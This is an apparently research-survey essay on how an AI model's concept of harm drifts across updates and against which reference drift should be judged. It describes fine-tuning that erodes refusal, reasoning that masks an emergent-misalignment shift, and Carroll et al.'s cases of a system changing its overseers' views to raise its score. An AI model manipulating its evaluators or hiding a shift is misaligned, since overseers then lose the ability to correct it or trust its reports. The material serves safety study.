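Stream learning treats error as the distance between a model's answers and the right ones. If the reviewers who label the messages can change their standard, the measured error at time t is the share of messages on which the assistant's verdict differs from the one the reviewers would give at time t. It therefore measures disagreement between the assistant and the reviewers, either of which may have changed.

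Suppose the developers take one fixed set of messages, run January's and June's assistants on it, and have the reviewers label it in January and again, without seeing the old labels, in June. These are the rates of disagreement:

| | January's labels | June's labels |
|---|---|---|
| January's assistant | 10% | 18% |
| June's assistant | 18% | 10% |

An error monitor receives only the 10% from January and the 10% from June, so it reports no change. Disagreement is higher in the other two cells, where each month's assistant is scored against the other month's labels, which shows that both the assistant and the standard changed.

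Loss of resolution is the most misleading case. If a judge like the new Mistral supplied the labels and gave 93% of items the same score, a learner that always predicted that score would be wrong only 7% of the time. A drift detector would probably raise no alarm, because predictions would be more accurate than ever. Training on those labels would reward the learner for ignoring the differences between items, and a reset wouldn't help because the replacement would be trained on the same labels.

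## What is known about value concepts in language models that keep changing

If a judge's standard can change, researchers studying how an update changed a model need to keep the judge and the questions the same. Most studies of values in language models do this. They have found many changes in how models answer questions about harm, politics or their own conduct, but they rarely show whether a model's concept of harm or fairness has changed.

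### Changes to weights and changes to context

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, a long training run that is too expensive to repeat often. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to update a model afterwards: continue pre-training on new text, fine-tune it on new tasks, or train it further on human preferences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that providers update models without changing their names, businesses fine-tune them for specialised work, and training pipelines train models on their own filtered outputs.

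A deployed system can also change while its weights stay the same, because its context can change. The context is what the model reads with each request, and it may include standing instructions, notes from earlier conversations and retrieved documents. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight update methods, some of which change only the context.

| What changes | Example | Effect on weights |
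|---|---|---|
| Model version | A provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name | Usually new weights |
| Further training | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Changes some or all weights |
| Added component | Cartridges, which trains a small new part for each stage | Main weights stay fixed |
| Temporary update | In-place TTT, which adjusts some weights for one input | Changes them, then resets them |
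| Stored memory | Notes or documents that the model reads when relevant | None |
| Instructions | ACE, which keeps editing a written playbook | None |

Forgetting can occur without any change in weights. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions, raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when it then revised the instructions for biology.

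A stored note that a group of friends enjoys trading insults could make the message assistant allow messages it used to block. The note would also change the vectors for those messages, so a frozen probe could become inaccurate even if the weights stayed the same. Deleting the note would undo the effect, whereas undoing a weight change requires a snapshot. The developers should therefore store January's instructions and notes along with January's weights. They could then run June's weights with January's context to measure how much of a change came from the weights.

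People outside the company usually can't make this comparison. Kaplan cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, but outside testers can't tell whether the provider had changed the weights or the instructions.

### What a different answer can mean

Suppose the assistant blocked 160 of 200 sarcastic insults in January and blocks only 100 of the same messages in June. Its verdicts have changed. One possible reason is a change in policy: it still treats the same messages as harmful but is more reluctant to block them. Another is a change in classification, where it no longer treats many sarcastic insults as harmful. These explanations need different evidence:

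| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Changed verdict | Both versions judge the same messages, and they differ by more than each version differs from itself |
| Changed policy, same classification | Verdicts change, but a separate measure of the classification gives the same result for the same messages |
| Changed classification | The separate measure changes for particular messages, after correcting for general movement of the vectors, and other tasks that depend on the concept change too |

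Even the first finding needs care, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan therefore recommends a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model. If the assistant reverses its verdict on 7% of messages when it judges them twice, a 7% difference between January and June is not evidence that the model was updated.

To check the classification, the developers could ask the assistant whether each message might hurt someone, without asking it to block anything. If its answers are the same in January and June, a change in policy is more likely. But these answers are outputs too, and training could change them without changing the internal classification. A probe avoids that problem, and a linear map can correct a probe that no longer fits the model. It would be better to fit the map to text unrelated to insults, because a map fitted to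 the sarcastic insults might remove the change the developers are looking for.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models offer an unusually good test because researchers can compare how a model represents a harmful request with whether it refuses. A chat system wraps each request in a template that ends with a few tokens marking the start of the model's reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that at the last token of the request, the model's internal vectors clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last token of the template, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

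To test whether these directions affect the model's judgment, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. They then steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its vectors as it ran. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

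The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction influences the judgment. The second is weaker evidence, because a direction that encourages negative replies would also produce "No". A commenter on the team's online summary, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by prompting the words that models use to refuse.

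Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This reversed the models' refusal behaviour but hardly changed their internal representation of harmfulness. According to the project's web page, it also had minimal impact on their internal representation of refusal, which is harder to explain because the behaviour had reversed.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ran a much larger test with ordinary training data. They fitted probes for harmfulness on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The training data covered general instructions, programming, school maths and medical questions. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in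 84 versions.

They measured the probe's sensitivity, d′, as a fraction of its value on the original model. These are the medians:

| | End of the request | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Probes at the end of the request worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and probes there missed a median of 39% of them with the original threshold in the versions with weakened refusal. Harmful and harmless requests were less separated at that point in versions whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

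One example is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused it. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the model began to plan the robbery. After the same amount of training on maths problems instead, it still refused. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, the request scored 1.02 at the end of the template before this training, 0.52 after Alpaca and 1.01 after maths.

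Any fine-tuning is expected to cause some change at the end of the template, because the model computes the first word of its answer there. Cao and colleagues checked for this with a probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm. At that position, the probe kept 72% of its separation in versions where refusal survived and 58% in versions where it weakened. In the versions with weakened refusal, the harmfulness probe therefore lost much more than this general change would explain.

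This is the best evidence so far that a model's policy can change while its underlying classification stays the same, though it applies most clearly to obvious cases. The harmful requests came from safety-test collections and the harmless ones from ordinary instruction datasets, so the original probes separated them almost perfectly. Suppose harmless requests score around 0, harmful ones around 10, and the threshold is 5. If a group of borderline requests moves from 6 to 4, the model has reclassified them, but the clear groups remain just as far apart. Cao and colleagues also point out that a probe shows what information the vectors carry, not whether the model uses it.

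### When reasoning hides a change

Kaplan found a case where a model's internal state changed but its answers stayed the same. He fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. He tested them for self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. The first two tests used 30 questions each, with six wordings per question.

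As the share of harmful advice in the training data rose, Llama's answers and internal readings changed together. Qwen, which reasons before answering, showed a steady change in its internal readings, but its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. The shift appeared in its answers at 90%. When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, its answers changed steadily with the share of harmful advice.

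A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much, though that estimate is less certain. An operator who shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that earlier tests missed.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes the method that produced the internal readings. The method tracks a model's vectors along seven directions associated with traits relevant to alignment. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift along these directions. The readings measure the model's inclinations, so a change in them is closer to a change in policy than to a new concept of harm.

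One internal axis may still affect some behaviours differently from others. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on tasks that were not necessarily harmful. Qwen3-14B became riskier on average in disinformation, cyber and fraud, but safer in copyright. Kaplan likewise found a shift concentrated in particular areas, which a single score over all his questions would have missed.

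### How training changes a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied how training changes language models' answers to questions about values that people disagree on. They trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion.

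The models answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. If v is the average probability of a stance, the drift magnitude between two copies is simply

M = v(later) − v(earlier)

The first phase was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of neutral answers on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the probability of neutral answers by 0.01 and of supportive answers by 0.15.

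These differences reflect the stances in each dataset's examples. Among the relevant items, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. People often use these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so they may change its stances unintentionally.

The second phase was preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tested three algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, and concluded that this phase causes "minimal to no value drift". Their own results for UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, don't fully support that. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer:

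| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The increase of 0.27 is larger than the 0.15 counted as a real effect of Alpaca, though the topics differ. DPO hardly changed support for climate action but raised opposition to it by 0.10. Neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations of topic and algorithm. A fairer conclusion would be that preference training usually changed stances less than WildChat did, but sometimes changed them substantially.

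Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to ordinary preference datasets, in which the better and worse answers usually express similar values. To test this, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a value and the other opposed it. When DPO rewarded support on these pairs, the probability of a supportive answer on immigration rose by 0.53, compared with 0.02 on UltraFeedback. But SimPO raised it by only 0.15, slightly less than on UltraFeedback, and PPO left it unchanged. The results therefore support the explanation for DPO but not for SimPO or PPO. Some of the difference could come from the models' starting points, because a model that already gives mostly supportive answers has less room to change.

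Because the questions and the judge are fixed, the study measures drift in the learner alone. The researchers judged 100 answers themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. A constant bias in the judge would affect both copies of the model, so much of it would cancel out.

Bhatia and colleagues measured stance, which can change even when the meaning of a concept stays the same. A model may become more supportive of immigration because it now counts something different as fair, because it gives fairness more weight, or because it has learned to agree with whatever a question proposes. The neutral answers after training on WildChat could also reflect a change in how the model responds. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that these answers come from the cautious style of GPT-3.5, which wrote the example answers, and a model can copy that style without changing its concept of fairness.

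### Agents that rewrite their own values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, studied values that an agent reads as text. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. At the start of each session, the agent read a file containing a short value statement. The four statements, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, expressed openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. One control group had no value statement, and another had irrelevant text of similar length.

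In the main experiments, the system restored the original statement before every session. Agents with openness values, which told them to prefer bold changes, did better on average across six tasks than agents without values. Agents with conservation values, which favoured proven approaches, did worse.

In a follow-up on one task, a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, the agents could edit their values in every session and keep the edits. The safety rules stayed fixed. Each group had ten runs, with these average final scores:

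| Starting values | Fixed | Agent could revise |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from about 60,000 points to 20,000. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. The statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. Liang and colleagues call this reading of the statements preliminary, and they didn't test the revised statements on other tasks.

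The paper concludes that people still need to design the values, because revision made the best group worse. But revision also improved the worst group, and the average over all six groups fell by less than 0.4%. The case for human design is therefore stronger when someone already knows which values suit the task.

The agents could have reached similar scores without coming to hold similar values. If every agent filled its file with advice about polygons, the original statements would matter less, and that alone would make the scores converge. The statements are also more about styles of work than about harm or fairness. The model's weights never changed, so restoring the original file would undo the drift in the instructions, but the program would still contain whatever the agent had built under the revised ones.

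### What alignment-drift metrics compare

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured how safety changes when a model learns one task after another. They define alignment drift after task t as

Δ(t) = VISAGE(θ₀) − VISAGE(θ_t)

where θ₀ is the starting model and θ_t is the current one. To compute VISAGE, they make many small random changes to a model's weights and measure how often harmful requests succeed each time. The score is the average of 100% minus that success rate. A model therefore scores well if it refuses harmful requests and keeps refusing them when its weights change slightly.

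Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct started with a VISAGE safety score of 78.5. Fine-tuning it on a random fifth of Dolly, a general instruction dataset, lowered the score to 57.0, a drift of 21.5. Choosing the examples with the largest gradients, which push the weights hardest, increased the drift to 29.7, while choosing examples with moderate gradients reduced it to 13.0. The large gradients came mainly from tasks with very short answers, which differ from the model's usual wordy style. So examples can weaken safety because of their format, even if they have nothing to do with values.

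They then trained three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the stages:

| Training examples | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

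VISAGE measures drift from the starting model on a fixed test of harmful requests, so any fault the starting model already had counts as zero drift. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, could get a perfect score. The metric also can't distinguish a change in policy from a change in classification, and the results of Cao and colleagues suggest that much of this drift could be a change in policy.

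Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measured drift in a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. They describe this as recursive self-improvement, but each cycle works through a new prompt containing feedback, not through training. Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the model's first answer to the same task:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

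The index's four parts measure changes in meaning, in the overall distribution of answers, in format and in vocabulary. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44. Over 189 tasks in programming, maths and truthfulness, the index averaged 0.335, and the average quality score rose from 0.680 to 0.768. Drift without the safeguards was not measured, so the low average doesn't show that the safeguards prevented drift.

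Comparing later answers with the first can reveal slow drift. But the index measures how different an answer is, not whether it is worse. Correcting a bad answer and reorganising it would raise the score, while reversing the verdict of a long answer by changing "safe" to "unsafe" might barely affect it. The semantic part can add at most 0.38 to the score, so it can't cross the threshold alone. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index may miss a misalignment already present in the first answer, and that human evaluators may drift too.

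### The missing long-run study

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have followed a value concept in one language model through a long series of weight updates. Cao and colleagues measured how models classified harmful requests, but only during and after single fine-tuning runs of 200 steps. Bach and colleagues trained models on several tasks in a row, but measured whether harmful requests succeeded, not how the models classified them. Bhatia and colleagues followed models' stances through two phases of training, but did not test what the models counted as fair or harmful.

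Most research on continual learning is not about value concepts. Chen and colleagues' survey of work from 2020 to early 2026 includes changing preferences and safety constraints among the field's problems, but it emphasises measures of forgetting and of knowledge transfer between tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests whether models can learn facts that changed between four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. For those facts, the newest copy supplies the correct answer.

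Nobody has shown that repeated updates gradually change what a model treats as harmful or fair, or that these concepts stay stable while the model's behaviour changes. Borderline cases, such as sarcastic insults, would be the most informative because a small change in the concept could reverse their classification.

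## What could count as an error without a fixed labeler

Researchers who followed a model's concept of harm through years of updates would still have to decide which changes were errors. In stream learning, a model is wrong when its prediction differs from the label y, provided that y exists apart from the learner, as a meter reading does in forecasting electricity demand. For a value concept such as harm, y is a labeler's answer, and the labeler's standard may change too.

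Take an invented case. The developers of the message assistant keep 100 messages fixed and run the assistant on them in March and again in September:

| | Harmful in September | Harmless in September |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in March | 19 | 1 |
| Harmless in March | 7 | 73 |

The assistant called 20 messages harmful in March and 26 in September, changing its verdict on 8. A human panel labeled the same messages in September and disagreed with the assistant on 3. The developers then asked reviewers to consider the 8 changes at length, with arguments on both sides. The reviewers endorsed 6 of the changes but not the other 2.

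The drift is therefore 8, 3 or 2, depending on whether the reference is the assistant's past verdicts, the present overseers' verdicts, or the verdicts people endorse after reflection. The panel labeled all 100 messages, but the reviewers considered only the 8 changes, so the reviewers couldn't find a mistake that the assistant made in both months. At least one of the panel's 3 disagreements must be about a message other than the 2 rejected changes.

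### The assistant's past verdicts

The argument for using the past self as the reference is that it keeps behavior predictable. The developers tested March's assistant and its users have adapted to it, while nobody has tested the later changes. A stored version also isn't affected by fatigue or persuasion. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses such a reference for simulated people played by language models. It counts a persona as having drifted if its position on a value over all its conversations differs from its position in the first two. By the stricter of two criteria, 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. Even when few personas drifted, the simulated population could end up with a different mix of values from the one the experimenters intended.

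A fixed reference can also lock in mistakes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses θ for everything in a person's state of mind that affects their evaluations, and R_θ for the ratings they would give in that state. If θ changes, someone has to choose which state's ratings to use. Suppose an AI system always uses the ratings from the initial state, θ₀, and its user Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more conspiracy content. The system will keep showing it to him, and if he loses interest, it will try to revive that interest.

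A fixed reference also doesn't stop a system from changing people. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial ambition urges him to become a poet, and keeps urging him after he has come to hate it.

If the reviewers are right, restoring March's assistant in the message case would remove 2 faults and undo 6 improvements. A defender of the past self can reply that developers can use it as a reference without restoring it. They can examine the 8 messages where the two assistants differ, then adopt September's assistant as the new reference. This is a good reply, but comparison with the past self then measures only change, and someone else has to decide which changes were errors.

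Several stream-learning tools become usable again if the snapshot f₀ supplies the labels. Then y = f₀(x), so P(y|x) can't change and real drift is impossible by definition. DDM or ADWIN can monitor how often the current assistant disagrees with the snapshot, without any human labels. On live traffic, though, a rise in disagreement may mean only that senders are writing more of the messages on which the two versions differ. Anchor sets can keep their original labels, and rehearsing old examples is always appropriate. An alarm then means that the assistant has moved away from its earlier verdicts, whether or not it should have.

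### The present overseers' verdicts

The main reason to measure error against the current panel is that its members are accountable. If the assistant blocks a message, the sender can appeal to them, and they can explain the decision and change it. They also know things that March's assistant didn't, such as which nicknames have since become insults.

But the panel's standard can also change, and some of that change is noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others varied more randomly. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind and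 ignore the effects of fatigue, but note that choices alone reveal little about why someone changed.

Noise of this size could explain all of the panel's disagreement with the assistant. Suppose three reviewers share one standard, and each departs from it at random on 10% of messages. Their majority verdict is wrong whenever at least two of them err on the same message, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or almost 3 messages in 100.

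Influence is a more serious problem because it can make the disagreement disappear. Carroll and colleagues show this with a version of Bob who starts out disliking conspiracies. If the system uses his ratings at each moment, it loses 100 points for the first conspiracy it shows him, but that conspiracy also converts him, and the system gains 100 for each later one. Its total is positive by the third step. If it counts only his final opinion of everything that happened, converting him raises its score from the first step. Carroll and colleagues compare this second objective to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it, and suggest this may be why such models flatter people. The message assistant could similarly reduce its disagreement with the panel by changing the panel's mind.

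One reply is to shield some overseers from the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues discuss an objective that uses the preferences people would have had without the AI system. The developers could approximate it with a second panel whose members never see the assistant's verdicts. If both panels give the same labels, the first panel's agreement with the assistant is less likely to be due to the assistant's influence. But people's views don't necessarily improve when left alone, and the second panel's labels would leave out anything worthwhile that the first panel learned from the assistant.

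*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to distinguish learning from distortion in people's conversations with AI systems. It counts a change of values as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. This is a reasonable way to sort conversations, but a user manipulated by an AI might feel the same.

With the panel as the reference, almost the whole detect-and-adapt loop is usable. The panel supplies y, and a change in its standard counts as real drift and makes its old labels out of date. Test-then-train evaluation, error monitors and windows of recent examples keep their usual meaning. However, the loop will adapt to a change in the panel's labels whether it comes from careful thought, fatigue or outside influence. The developers therefore also need to monitor the panel, by having it relabel old messages without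 seeing the earlier labels and by testing whether the assistant's verdicts affect its answers.

### The verdicts people endorse after reflection

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that guarding against harmful value drift requires a stance on which values are better. Using the past self as the reference doesn't provide one, because every change in the assistant then counts as drift. Using the present panel doesn't either, because every change in the panel's own standard then counts as correct. Reflection at least lets people find that a change was an improvement.

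The best-known account of such reflection is the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, the method starts with considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that would explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they may revise either, until the two agree. In the wide version of the method, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. Rawls calls even firm convictions "provisional fixed points".

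Suppose the reviewers of the 8 changes begin with the principle that a message is harmful if it would humiliate its recipient. All 7 messages that the assistant has started to block are harmful by this principle. But 2 of them are from friends who enjoy teasing each other, and the reviewers are confident that these are harmless. They add an exception for teasing that both sides welcome, check it against other messages, and reject those 2 blocks. They endorse the other 5 blocks and the assistant's decision to stop blocking one message.

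Reflection may also make answers steadier. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people gave more stable preferences after being prompted to think about trade-offs. Some researchers apply the method to language models. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) treats human preference data as the judgments and a model's written constitution as the principles. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) has models search for a coherent set of answers and links this to greater accuracy and truthfulness. But critics of reflective equilibrium have long pointed out that a set of moral views can be coherent and still wrong.

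The judge may already have changed, which is a harder problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures reflective endorsement by how far the person, in their final state, still supports what happened. Bob would pass this test after his conversion. If September's assistant reviewed its own 8 changes, it would probably endorse them all, and the measured drift would be 0. Human reviewers who have worked with the assistant for six months have the same problem to a lesser degree. Even without any influence, the same person may reach a different equilibrium at a different time. The encyclopedia also cites a study in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

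Defenders can limit how much the result depends on the changed judge. The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that reviewers need a reason to abandon initially plausible commitments. For the assistant, this could mean that March's verdict stands unless the reviewers can explain what was wrong with it. Another philosopher, Norman Daniels, requires background theories to draw on judgments other than those the principles are meant to explain. By the same reasoning, September's assistant shouldn't supply the arguments for its own changes. The developers could also bring in reviewers who have never used the assistant. A change that survives such a review has better support than one nobody examined, although no reviewer is free of all influence.

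Reflection is slow, so the developers need tools that work with late and scarce labels. Suppose the two versions of the assistant disagree on 800 of 10,000 messages. Reviewers consider a random 100 of these and reject 25. The estimated drift is a quarter of 8%, or 2% of all messages, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 2.7%. The developers would also need to sample the messages on which the two versions agree, to look for shared mistakes. They can run an error monitor on the reviewed cases, though it will react slowly. They can also rehearse old examples whose labels a review has upheld, as long as they record the date of each label in case a later review overturns it.

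Carroll and colleagues also consider a way to avoid choosing a reference. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, whatever state of mind they were in. But in many settings, doing nothing may be the only policy that meets this standard. Similarly, requiring an update to satisfy all three references would rule out all 8 changes here, because the past self counts each one as a departure.

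### What past verdicts settle

Treating the past self as a reference assumes that March's verdicts show which concept the assistant had. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned this kind of assumption in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so the right answer would be 5. The suggestion is absurd, but all their earlier sums fit both rules, so their past use alone doesn't show that they meant plus.

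March's verdicts have the same limitation. Suppose all 100 messages are text, and in March the assistant blocked every threat among them. Those verdicts fit a rule against all threats, but they also fit a rule against only threats in text. If senders start sending threats in voice clips and the assistant lets the clips through, the March verdicts don't show whether it has broken its old rule or followed it.

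The developers can run March's snapshot on new messages, an option Kripke's sceptic doesn't allow for people. If the snapshot can process voice clips, they could define March's concept as whatever the snapshot would block. This resembles the theory that what a person means depends on how they are disposed to answer, and one objection to that theory is the error problem. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. Under the theory, 28 is correct for what Smith means. Similarly, the snapshot could never misapply March's concept. If a spelling mistake caused it to miss a threat, the concept would exclude that threat. Verdicts are therefore a good way to measure change in the learned concept, but they can't show which verdicts were mistaken.

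In Kripke's own solution, the community accepts that Smith means addition if Smith's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums. This supports using the present overseers as the reference. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, add that other speakers continually correct a person, whereas a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". An anchor set that nobody relabels is such a record. Barman, Naim and Asher also found that models could add almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on and then fail on longer numbers, so success on familiar cases hadn't shown that the models followed the rule.

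Anyone can check a long sum, but the only check on a verdict about harm may be the community's agreement. If that agreement is what makes a verdict right, the community as a whole can't be wrong, and a panel that had grown lenient through tiredness would be correct by definition.

### Changing a view or changing the subject

Some of the assistant's 8 changes may mean that it now recognises harm better. It may also have begun to classify messages by something other than harm. Philosophers discuss a similar problem in conceptual engineering, the project of improving the concepts people use. In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected to Rudolf Carnap's practice of replacing everyday concepts with more precise ones. Strawson argued that if the new concept differs from the old one, answers that use it change the subject instead of solving the original problem.

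Herman Cappelen replies in *Fixing Language* (2018) that a word's topic can stay the same even when the exact set of things it applies to changes. Cogburn's 2019 review of the book illustrates this with salad. Chefs now serve salads that few people in the 1970s would have recognised as salads, but a diner can still discuss both kinds in one conversation. By this standard, 8 changed verdicts don't show that the assistant has changed the subject.

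Cogburn also describes how hard it can be to separate a new belief from a new meaning. Scientists concluded that phlogiston, once thought to explain burning, doesn't exist, but when they radically revised their theory of atoms, they concluded that earlier scientists had held false beliefs about atoms. They could perhaps have described either discovery the other way round. Other philosophers are less satisfied with Cappelen's reply. Sundell (2020) argues in *Changing the Subject* that it works for everyday judgments about whether people are discussing the same thing, but not for a more theoretical version of the objection. Sawyer argues in *The role of concepts in fixing language* that explaining how a topic continues requires concepts, which Cappelen's theory doesn't use. *The Old Problem Problem* argues that nobody has yet fully answered Strawson.

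The assistant's developers can make progress without settling this debate. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, propose that several kinds of continuity matter, and that their importance depends on people's purposes. People may want to communicate smoothly, draw the same inferences as before, or keep talking about what mattered in the old use of a word. For a word such as "good", its normative role, the part it plays in deciding what to do, may be what matters.

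This suggests that the number of changed verdicts is a poor measure of whether the assistant still has the same concept. Suppose one update teaches it that humiliating jokes can hurt people, which changes 8 verdicts, and another teaches it to block whatever might bring complaints to the company, which changes 3. Only the first update preserves the purpose of protecting people. To tell the two apart, the developers could test the assistant on messages where harm and complaints diverge, such as a threat to someone too frightened to complain.

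Belleri (2021) distinguishes inquiries that permit a change of meaning from those that don't. If the company publishes a yearly count of harmful messages, it needs to keep one definition so that the figures are comparable. Its moderation policy can adopt a better definition at any time. The 6 endorsed changes would therefore be errors for the yearly count but improvements for the policy.

### Goals that refer to a discarded model of the world

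A concept can also stop having a clear meaning when the learner replaces the world model used to define it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal becomes unclear.

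de Blanc proposes translating the goal. Let O₀ and O₁ be the old and new models, and let U be a utility function that scores each state of O₀. A map φ turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The agent can then score a new state by the average utility of the old states it maps to, written U∘φ.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. The agent can predict the result of an action directly in the new model, or it can translate its current state into the old model, predict the result there and translate that back. If the maps are good, the two predictions nearly match. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of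 how far one probability distribution is from another.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs was approximately this:

| New cell | Old cell |
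|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new fifth cell therefore gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. If its goal had been the old third cell, the new fourth cell would get 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

But the map can't show what the programmers wanted. "The right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" were the same cell in the old corridor but are different cells in the new one, just as plus and quus give different answers for larger numbers. The map points to the right-hand end because the wall and the sensors make the right-hand ends of the two corridors alike. If the programmers had cared about the distance from a door on the left, the agent would now go to the wrong place.

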